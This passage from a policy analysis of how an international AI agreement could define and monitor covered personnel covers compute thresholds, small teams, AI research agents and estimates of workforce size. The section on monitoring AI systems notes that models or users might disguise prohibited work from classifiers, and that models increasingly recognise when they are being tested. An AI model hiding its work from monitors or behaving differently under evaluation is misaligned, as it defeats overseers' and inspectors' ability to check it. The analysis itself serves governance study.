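Ord's rough rule is that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who looks only at training compute would put the two in very different categories, and Ord thinks this could make regulating by training compute unworkable. Adding inference compute to the total would not easily fix the problem, because a model's danger would then depend partly on how somebody uses it.

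He also says that many ways of spending more on inference stop helping after a while, and that getting past that plateau takes scientists and engineers considerable research. But the plateaus are shifting to higher levels of compute. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly regard training limits as a useful first filter that is not enough on its own.

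Heavy use of inference also limits how many tasks a group can do. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which an agreement would already monitor. That seems right for a group that needs thousands of copies of a model.

A small team can use a small cluster to make many attempts at one hard problem, which is useful if it can check the answers automatically. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which would fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. If the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as R1 does, and the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, they could generate about 180,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each in a day.

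### The people behind the starting model

These routes need few people only for the last step. Four people wrote the paper by Akgül and colleagues, ten wrote the s1 paper, and Land worked alone. But s1 started from Alibaba's model and was trained using Google's, and R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which took 2,048 chips, 55 days and a team with 199 people on its published list. Land used the work of three of the largest AI developers, one of which credited 470 people on GPT-5.

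These hidden workers matter to an agreement only when the small team still needs them, as Land did. He used all three models through the companies' own services, so any of the companies could have cut him off. He also had little control over how the services worked. In the official run, OpenAI's privacy settings disabled the tools that his code-writing attempts relied on, and in the public run, 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed. Staff at such companies could also be useful witnesses, as cloud technicians could.

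Once a company has released a model's parameters, people can use the model without any further help from the company's engineers. Monitoring those engineers might still prevent the next release, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the model already released.

A reasonable guess is that people who have done similar work before could complete a project like s1 or Land's with a team of one to three, and a reinforcement-learning run on hundreds of chips with a team of five to ten. They need to be good at choosing data and testing models, but they don't need the much rarer skill of keeping thousands of chips working together.

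### When the starting model is open-weight

With an open-weight model, a team can do any post-training it can afford and run the result on its own chips, without going through a provider. It also avoids most of the wait for training costs to fall. The company with $10 million that would have to wait 3.1 years to match a $1 billion model can download an equally capable one if somebody publishes it sooner.

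Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The lag may have changed since then, because it depends on what a few companies decide to publish.

A change in the lag would matter a lot to a small team. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year and methods are improving threefold to tenfold, so the effective compute behind the best models grows 15-fold to 50-fold a year. A three-month lag is then a gap of only two to three times in training compute, smaller than most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found. A one-year lag would be a gap of 15 to 50 times, which cheap improvements would close only for some narrow skills. The leaders use the same improvements, so a small team wouldn't catch up with them, but it could plausibly reach a fixed threshold that they had only just passed.

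Ord expects open-weight models to matter less if new capabilities come mainly from extra compute at inference, because each user would then have to pay for that compute. Like other running costs, this expense would do little to stop a group that needs a dangerous capability only a few times.

Limits on post-training cannot close this gap either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have no independent way to check whether developers use distillation or fine-tuning to avoid a threshold. The draft agreement would add inspections, and its post-training limit might stop a run the size of R1's. But s1 needed only about 10^19 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of that limit, and its developers used sixteen H100s, which the draft would not require them to declare.

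## How far do AI coding and research agents replace the people needed?

The estimates above of the smallest workable teams are for projects where people do most of the engineering. AI agents now do much of it at the leading developers. An agent is a model that works in a loop, writing code, running it and correcting it, sometimes for hours without help. A team with good agents might reach a fixed capability with fewer people even if the compute requirement stopped falling.

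Most published numbers come from the agents' developers, who benefit when their products look capable. The numbers also measure how much work the agents do, not how many fewer people a project needs.

### What the developers measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates the share, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

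Lines of code are a poor measure of labour, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the fixes did not replace anyone.

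Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades both research and coding work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

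Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

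To get from such measures to a headcount, one also needs to know how long people spend supervising. Suppose agents do a share s of the work, and directing and checking them takes people a fraction r of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The human work that remains is

1 − s + s·r.

If agents do 26% of the work, and reviewing it takes people 10% of the time they would have needed to do it themselves, a team of ten can shrink to about eight. If agents do 90% of the work, the team can shrink to two, but it still needs five or six people if review takes 50% of the time. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, so review time may matter more than the share of work done by agents, which is the figure Anthropic publishes.

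### How much faster the work goes

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as making every employee work four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive.

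The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

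METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. If progress did double, though, effective labour may have much more than doubled, because progress also depends on compute and extra effort brings diminishing returns. I would guess that Anthropic's staff could now repeat their 2024 work with fewer than half as many people, but nobody has tested this.

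METR's estimate also warrants caution, because the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. If a developer progresses faster without its compute growing faster, its methods or data must be improving faster. Others would need less compute to reach the same capability if they learned how to make those improvements, but for now much of this gain stays inside one company.

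### Where agents still need a good researcher

Agents do best when somebody has already defined success. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code left plenty of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up as much.

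Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Work was scored by the share of a performance gap it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

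In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the failure is consistent with Anthropic's report that its own models are much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running.

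Matching a capability that another developer has already reached looks more like the tasks agents do well, because the follower can measure its progress on existing benchmarks. A clear goal also helped the engineer who used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, since the new version had to do what the original did. But the port did not involve keeping thousands of chips running in lockstep for months, so it gives little evidence about how well agents could handle the hardest part of training a frontier model.

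After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. Small teams lack the skill to find such faults, and agents may now supply some of it. But Anthropic picked this example. According to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR still judges that AI cannot make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

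### Fewer people on each project

A leading developer can use its agents to do more with the same staff, as Anthropic seems to be doing. A project that only wants to match a known capability can instead use agents to reduce the size of its team. If agents halve the human work, a run on thousands of chips might need five to ten experienced people instead of ten to twenty. The reduction is smaller for a project on one server, which needs only one or two people even without agents.

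A smaller team is harder to discover. If each member had an independent 5% chance of reporting the project (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 64% for a team of twenty, 40% for a team of ten, and 10% for a team of two. A smaller team is also easier to recruit secretly. Barnett points out that a government might struggle to hire top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

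Legal deterrence weakens for the same reason. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because investment would collapse and people would fear prison and social stigma, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban discourages a project partly by making each potential recruit more likely to refuse, and a project that needs two people can go ahead despite many more refusals than one that needs twenty.

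### Less expert people become able to do the work

Agents may also let people run projects they could not have run before. This would enlarge the group that an agreement has to consider, even as each project needs fewer people. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at tens of thousands, but counting every software engineer and every AI chip company employee would raise it to tens of millions. The smaller number makes sense while people supply the rare skills that frontier research needs. As agents supply more of those skills, there is less reason to exclude ordinary software engineers.

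The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first because the people directing Claude in Anthropic's figures are already experts. In one test that hints at the effect, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to go off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

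A model's advice seems to help most when the person is making a mistake. Beginners make more mistakes than experts, so they would presumably gain more from the advice if they could tell when to take it. But a beginner who cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one will sometimes replace the right choice with the wrong one, and on a rented cluster that can waste a lot of money.

### When a covert project needs no experts

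Most AI research today needs both experts and compute, but Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research, "only compute is needed". Elsewhere in the paper, he says a covert project would also need the parameters of a capable enough model. The project could download them if a developer had published them, or a state might steal them. Scher doubts that any company's security would stop a well-resourced state.

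The work might need little compute. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would let clusters of up to 16 go undeclared. Developers can only tell whether other ideas work by running larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

AI agents doing research need chips too. At the speed estimated earlier for a model like R1, sixteen H100s could run about 400 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, though memory might reduce that number and no chips would be left for experiments. Even so, a few dozen chips could run enough agents to form a sizeable research staff, if a model of that size were good enough. Scher considers AI systems much harder to detect than human researchers. Copies of a model have no employers or publications, and no colleagues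 who would notice their absence.

No developer claims yet that AI agents fully replace its researchers. People at Anthropic told METR that AI is speeding up research mainly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

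### Monitoring the AI systems instead

Automation also makes one part of the inspectors' task easier. Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Anthropic already monitors AI agents more closely than any human workforce would tolerate. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform, and software checked each action before it took effect. That software blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. An agreement could require similar checks for prohibited research wherever inspectors have access.

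The objections still apply, because people write many of the prompts, so an inspector who reads an agent's work is often reading its user's work too. Scher suggests that classifiers could screen the content and pass only suspicious cases to people, but users or the models might disguise what they are doing. A covert project would also keep its agents on unmonitored chips, and because running a model takes so few chips, Scher thinks this kind of monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

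An agreement could instead try to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that caps code at 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below some limit on tests of AI research. He concedes that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. The rule would also come too late for any capable model that already existed when the agreement began. A state could delete its copies, but Barnett points out that it would have no way to prove to others that none remained.

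## Should covered personnel be defined by compute or by capability?

An agreement that monitors people needs a clause specifying whom each government must list. A compute-based clause might read, "Covered personnel are all persons who work on a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP." A capability-based clause might read, "Covered personnel are all persons who train or modify an AI system able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help." If that ability, Y, takes 10^25 FLOP when governments sign, the two clauses at first cover much the same people. But the compute needed for Y keeps falling, so the capability-based clause comes to cover people whom the compute-based clause misses.

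The second clause covers only people who "train or modify" a capable system. If it covered everyone who "works on" one, it would include every programmer who builds a product on a commercial model that has the ability.

### The same three years under each definition

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models will exceed various amounts of training compute by 2028. They project the world's total AI compute, assume that 30–40% of it goes to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. In their forecast, the number of new models above this threshold rises from about 22 a year to 48.

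The table combines these medians with the assumption that Y took 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and takes a tenth as much compute each year as the year before. Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply about 15 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, so lowering the compute threshold tenfold adds about 15 runs a year. The staff figures are based on 200 people for every run above 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the published lists for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and about a third as many for each tenfold drop in compute.

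| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for Y (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| New runs above a fixed 10^25 line | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Staff on those runs | 4,400 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| New runs above a line that falls with Y | 22 | 47 | 70 | 93 |
| Staff on those runs | 4,400 | 7,300 | 9,200 | 10,900 |

Under the fixed compute line, the list of covered personnel more than doubles because companies buy more chips, and it would grow even if training methods never improved. As methods do improve, people can build increasingly capable models without appearing on the list. Even if methods became only three times as efficient each year, a run just under the line in 2028 could match one that took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. In April 2025, only two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP. A team could therefore match some of the best models of 2025 without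 any member being on the list.

The agreement has to lower its compute trigger a thousandfold in three years to keep covering Y. On these numbers, lowering the trigger adds only 1,300 people, or 13%, because most of the staff work on the largest runs, which both definitions cover. But those 1,300 people work in the small teams that a fixed trigger would not cover.

The real number would probably be much larger. Kumar and Manning rely on a database of notable models, which includes a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $16,500 at the March 2026 rental price, will rarely qualify. If 1,000 unlisted teams of six trained models at that scale in 2028, the falling line would cover another 6,000 people. But many runs above the trigger would use ordinary methods and never reach Y. The table also double-counts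 anyone who works on two runs.

### Why treaty drafters prefer compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, so a government could list the staff before the model exists. A cloud company can check the estimate against its own records without seeing the customer's code or data.

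Inspectors can also check compute by elimination. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors verify it. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Inspectors can't check capability this way because there is no fixed stock of it to account for.

A numerical compute threshold also leaves less to argue about than a description of capability. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

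Negotiators still have to choose a compute threshold, and the published proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four name a threshold. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, that range amounts to three years of progress. Two of the proposals would also regulate clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, about 100 or 1,000 H100s, whereas the MIRI draft starts at 16 H100s.

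Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares startups and academics and puts the burden on the richest developers. This suits domestic regulation of the largest models, but it is a defect in a personnel agreement meant to cover everyone able to reach Y, because after a few years small teams can reach Y too.

### What a count of operations misses

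Compute is only indirectly related to risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. The risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to determine what the developer must do next. American regulators already take a similar approach to pollution, carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant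 exceeds a set concentration.

The reply is convincing when crossing the line only means sending a notification, because a false alarm does little harm. It is weaker when crossing the line could allow foreign officials to interview an engineer. It also does less to answer the objection that the line becomes obsolete. Heim and Koessler describe better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair to the developers, but either way an inspectorate misses people who can reach Y.

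Developers can also deliberately circumvent a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on inference. A compute clause has to specify which of this work counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute. That recommendation is weaker now that some developers use about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with a separate limit on post-training.

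*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes American policy more broadly for coming to define the frontier by training FLOP, cluster size and chip performance instead of by what systems do in real operations. The criticism applies with some force to personnel, because a specialist who turns a modest model into a working cyberweapon may never work on a large training run.

### Why a capability is hard to test for

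A capability clause directly addresses what governments fear, and its wording can stay the same as methods improve. It also covers a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger security. But these companies choose their own tests and run them on their own models, while a treaty would need tests that rival governments trust.

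A strict capability clause would cover a model's developers only after they had succeeded, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A clause about people who intend to reach capability Y would cover them earlier, but inspectors would have to prove intent.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails with a simple prompt may pass with better tools, further training or a hundred attempts. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to apply such enhancements before they judge a model. Under a treaty, a government that wants to keep its engineers off the list has an incentive to let its own evaluators try less hard. The other side would therefore have to run the tests itself, and Scher and Thiergart note that it would need assurance that it had received the right model. Both sides would also need protection for their secrets.

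Even an honest and thorough test can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because someone else may find a way to make the model succeed where it failed. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He would treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

A pure capability definition can be hard to apply. The MIRI draft, for example, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not test for this, so in practice the draft relies on its compute limits.

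### Using capability to set a compute trigger

An agreement could aim to contain capability Y but use compute to decide who must declare themselves. Each year, the parties would estimate the minimum compute needed to reach Y and lower the threshold to match. Heim and Koessler's principle of attaching light requirements to crude measures and heavy ones to precise measures is useful for setting the duties that follow. People working on any run above the threshold could then have to make only a declaration, while a positive test for Y would lead to interviews and closer monitoring. A negative test should not remove anyone from the list, because it is weak evidence that a model lacks Y.

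The yearly revision could easily become a political fight. Estimates of catch-up progress range from about twofold to fiftyfold a year, so each government could find an expert to support the number it prefers. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a lasting change. A veto would leave the old threshold in place, and the agreement would cover less each year. The parties could instead agree to cut the threshold automatically, perhaps tenfold a year, unless both voted for something else. A deadlock would then leave the agreement too strict instead of too loose.

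There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler mention evidence that the models above it are harmless, and the growing cost of supervising many small developers. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. For an agreement about Y, the cost of supervision is a poor reason to raise the threshold, because the people no longer covered can still build Y. A better reason would be good evidence that society can now defend itself against Y.

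Indexing works only while inspectors can find the runs. In the table, the trigger falls to 10^22 FLOP in 2028, and the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared could easily complete a run of that size. Below that level, the agreement would still define covered personnel by compute, but inspectors would have to find them in some other way.

### A line that moves with the frontier

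Some definitions compare each model with the best current ones instead of setting a fixed compute or capability threshold. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes such definitions as a moving capability boundary and notes that the field still has no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would include any general-purpose system less than about a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests.

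A compute threshold that moves with the largest training run gives inspectors a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with almost no growth from 2025 to 2028, though their 90% interval is wide, at roughly 6 to 35. The workload stays level because older capabilities fall below the threshold as it rises. If Y was at the frontier in 2025, the people who reach it in 2028 would not be covered. This makes sense for a regulator who audits the leading companies, but it defeats the purpose of an agreement meant to contain Y.

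*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a moving threshold would cover very few systems if progress slowed and many if it suddenly sped up. It acknowledges that a specialised model could be dangerous in one field despite poor scores on general tests.

### Where existing laws draw the line

Existing laws mostly regulate companies and their models, and mostly use compute to decide which ones are covered. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so.

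The European rule for modified models shows how a compute test can miss improvements that take little compute. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3. An outside company that did the same work would probably fall well below the threshold.

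In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26 and counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can enact them. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

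Kumar and Manning's median forecast is seven models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 81 at the end of 2028. Laws with that threshold would therefore cover more companies, while small developers reached 2025 capabilities using too little compute to be covered.

SB 53 also defines a group of people by their job duties. Its whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition is meant to protect these people, not to monitor them. An engineer who keeps a training run going but has no responsibility for safety may fall outside it.

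An international agreement would need to define the people it protects much more broadly than the people it monitors. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with material information, along with family members at risk. That seems right, since cloud technicians and other outsiders can be useful witnesses.

### Employer, skill, access and past work

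The MIRI draft selects researchers for monitoring by their past work and present field, rather than by compute or capability. It would also place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research.

Employer is the easiest of these criteria to check, because companies keep payroll records. Scher would class developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk because of their expertise and resources, even if they only served their existing models after the agreement. But an employer test misses people who leave and everyone working on a covert project.

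A person's record of past work stays with them when they change jobs, and papers and contributor lists provide much of the evidence of it. A list based on past work tends to grow, because the draft's provisions on interviews and employment tracking set no date after which old work stops counting. It also misses newcomers, such as a student who learns to train models after the agreement takes effect and has no record for inspectors to find.

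Skill is the most relevant criterion for an agreement about capability, but it is the hardest to observe. No licence or examination separates people who can train a large model from those who can't, and the boundary shifts as coding agents take over more of the work. Scher's definition of a high-risk researcher combines skill with circumstances. It covers people who are relatively likely to carry out important restricted research, either because their permitted work is similar or because they have the expertise and resources.

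Access to chips is easier to observe, at least in the cloud. Ansari describes identity checks, similar to those banks carry out, on customers who rent large amounts of compute. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting the work between providers, unless the providers shared their records. An owner of a small private cluster would not appear in the records.

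An agreement could also cover anyone with access to the parameters of a capable model. That could be a short list while only one company has the parameters, but once the company publishes them, the criterion covers anyone with an internet connection.

Employer and past work look like the best basis for an initial list, because governments could check both from existing records. A compute trigger could then add newcomers who work on declared runs. Even with both, governments would miss a new team on a small private cluster, and extending the list to everyone with the necessary skills would make it far longer.

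### From hundreds of people to tens of millions

Scher and colleagues give five estimates that show how much depends on the definition.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, supported by one executive's guess of fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Six published contributor lists, with an allowance for other companies |
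| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Several million to tens of millions | Platform users, course enrolments and developer counts |

The smallest number is the least certain because it relies mainly on one manager, David Luan, and his guess about whom he would trust with a frontier project.

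The estimate of 5,000 has a firmer basis, but only 2,708 of that total comes from names on the six lists. The rest, almost half, is an allowance for companies that publish too few details. The lists also come from different years and follow different rules about whom to credit. A reasonable range is a few thousand to perhaps 10,000, which includes the staff figures in the earlier table.

Conference attendance is a weak guide to ability. Someone who goes to two conferences may be counted twice, many attendees are unlikely to train a large model, and some of the best engineers may not attend. The figure still gives a rough size for the research community, and it fits Scher's overall estimate of tens of thousands.

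The million hardware employees are a different group, since a technician in a chip factory may know nothing about training models. The ten companies employ 896,000 people in total, more than half of them at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers, and suggest that monitoring the manufacturers would be cheaper than monitoring their employees.

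The largest group can be counted only very roughly. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, about 4.8 million people had taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course, and the world had an estimated 47 million professional software developers. These groups overlap, and having an account or taking a course doesn't show that someone could train a model. But a team of one or two people using a single server could come from this pool.

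The largest group has roughly 100,000 times as many people as the smallest, while the number of staff covered by the fixed compute line in the earlier table only doubles in three years. If a treaty covered "AI researchers" without defining the term, one government could take it to cover 5,000 people and another 70,000.

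## Must the covered workforce grow every year?

When training takes less compute, more organisations can reach a given capability, but each can do so with fewer people. Total headcount rises only if the number of organisations grows faster than the average team shrinks.

### Organisations multiplied by staff

Suppose the number of organisations able to reach a capability varies as C^(−a), where C is the compute it needs, and the smallest workable team varies as C^b. Total staff S then varies as

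S ∝ C^(−a) × C^b = C^(b−a).

If the compute requirement falls f-fold in a year, total staff changes by a factor of f^(a−b). The table shows that factor for several pairs of exponents.

| a | b | 3-fold fall | 6-fold fall | 10-fold fall | 20-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
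| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The first row is only an illustration. The second uses the best guesses from the evidence on budgets and team sizes, under which the workforce would double every year if the compute requirement falls tenfold each year. But the plausible ranges, 0.5 to 1 for a and 0.4 to 0.8 for b, overlap. At the extremes, a tenfold fall could halve the workforce or quadruple it.

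Counts of models do little to narrow the range for a, and they are not counts of organisations. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, which implies an a of 1.2. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which would barely change the result. But Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, imply an a of only 0.3. They also decided against fitting a standard statistical distribution to past training runs because it is unclear whether any such distribution fits. A constant a is therefore a convenient simplification that should not be extrapolated across many orders of magnitude.

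Costs complicate the formula further, because a describes how the number of organisations responds to price, while b describes how team size responds to compute. If chips resume their 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, the number of organisations grows by another factor of 1.38 and no team gets smaller, so a doubling becomes 2.7-fold growth.

Salaries and data have the opposite effect. The hypothetical project has $49.5 million of compute costs and $20 million of other costs. Suppose compute becomes 15 times cheaper, with better methods contributing a factor of ten and chips the rest. If the $20 million all goes on data and stays the same, the number of organisations is multiplied by only 2.4 while teams shrink to about a third of their size, so total staff falls by a quarter. If it all goes on salaries and shrinks with the team, total staff grows by about half.

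### Large developers keep their staff

The formula also assumes that every organisation employs only the smallest workable team. When last year's capability takes a tenth of the compute, a developer with 500 people will use them to build something better rather than dismiss two thirds of them.

A more realistic version lets staff depend on each organisation's own budget. Adding up everyone from the threshold C to the largest budget M gives

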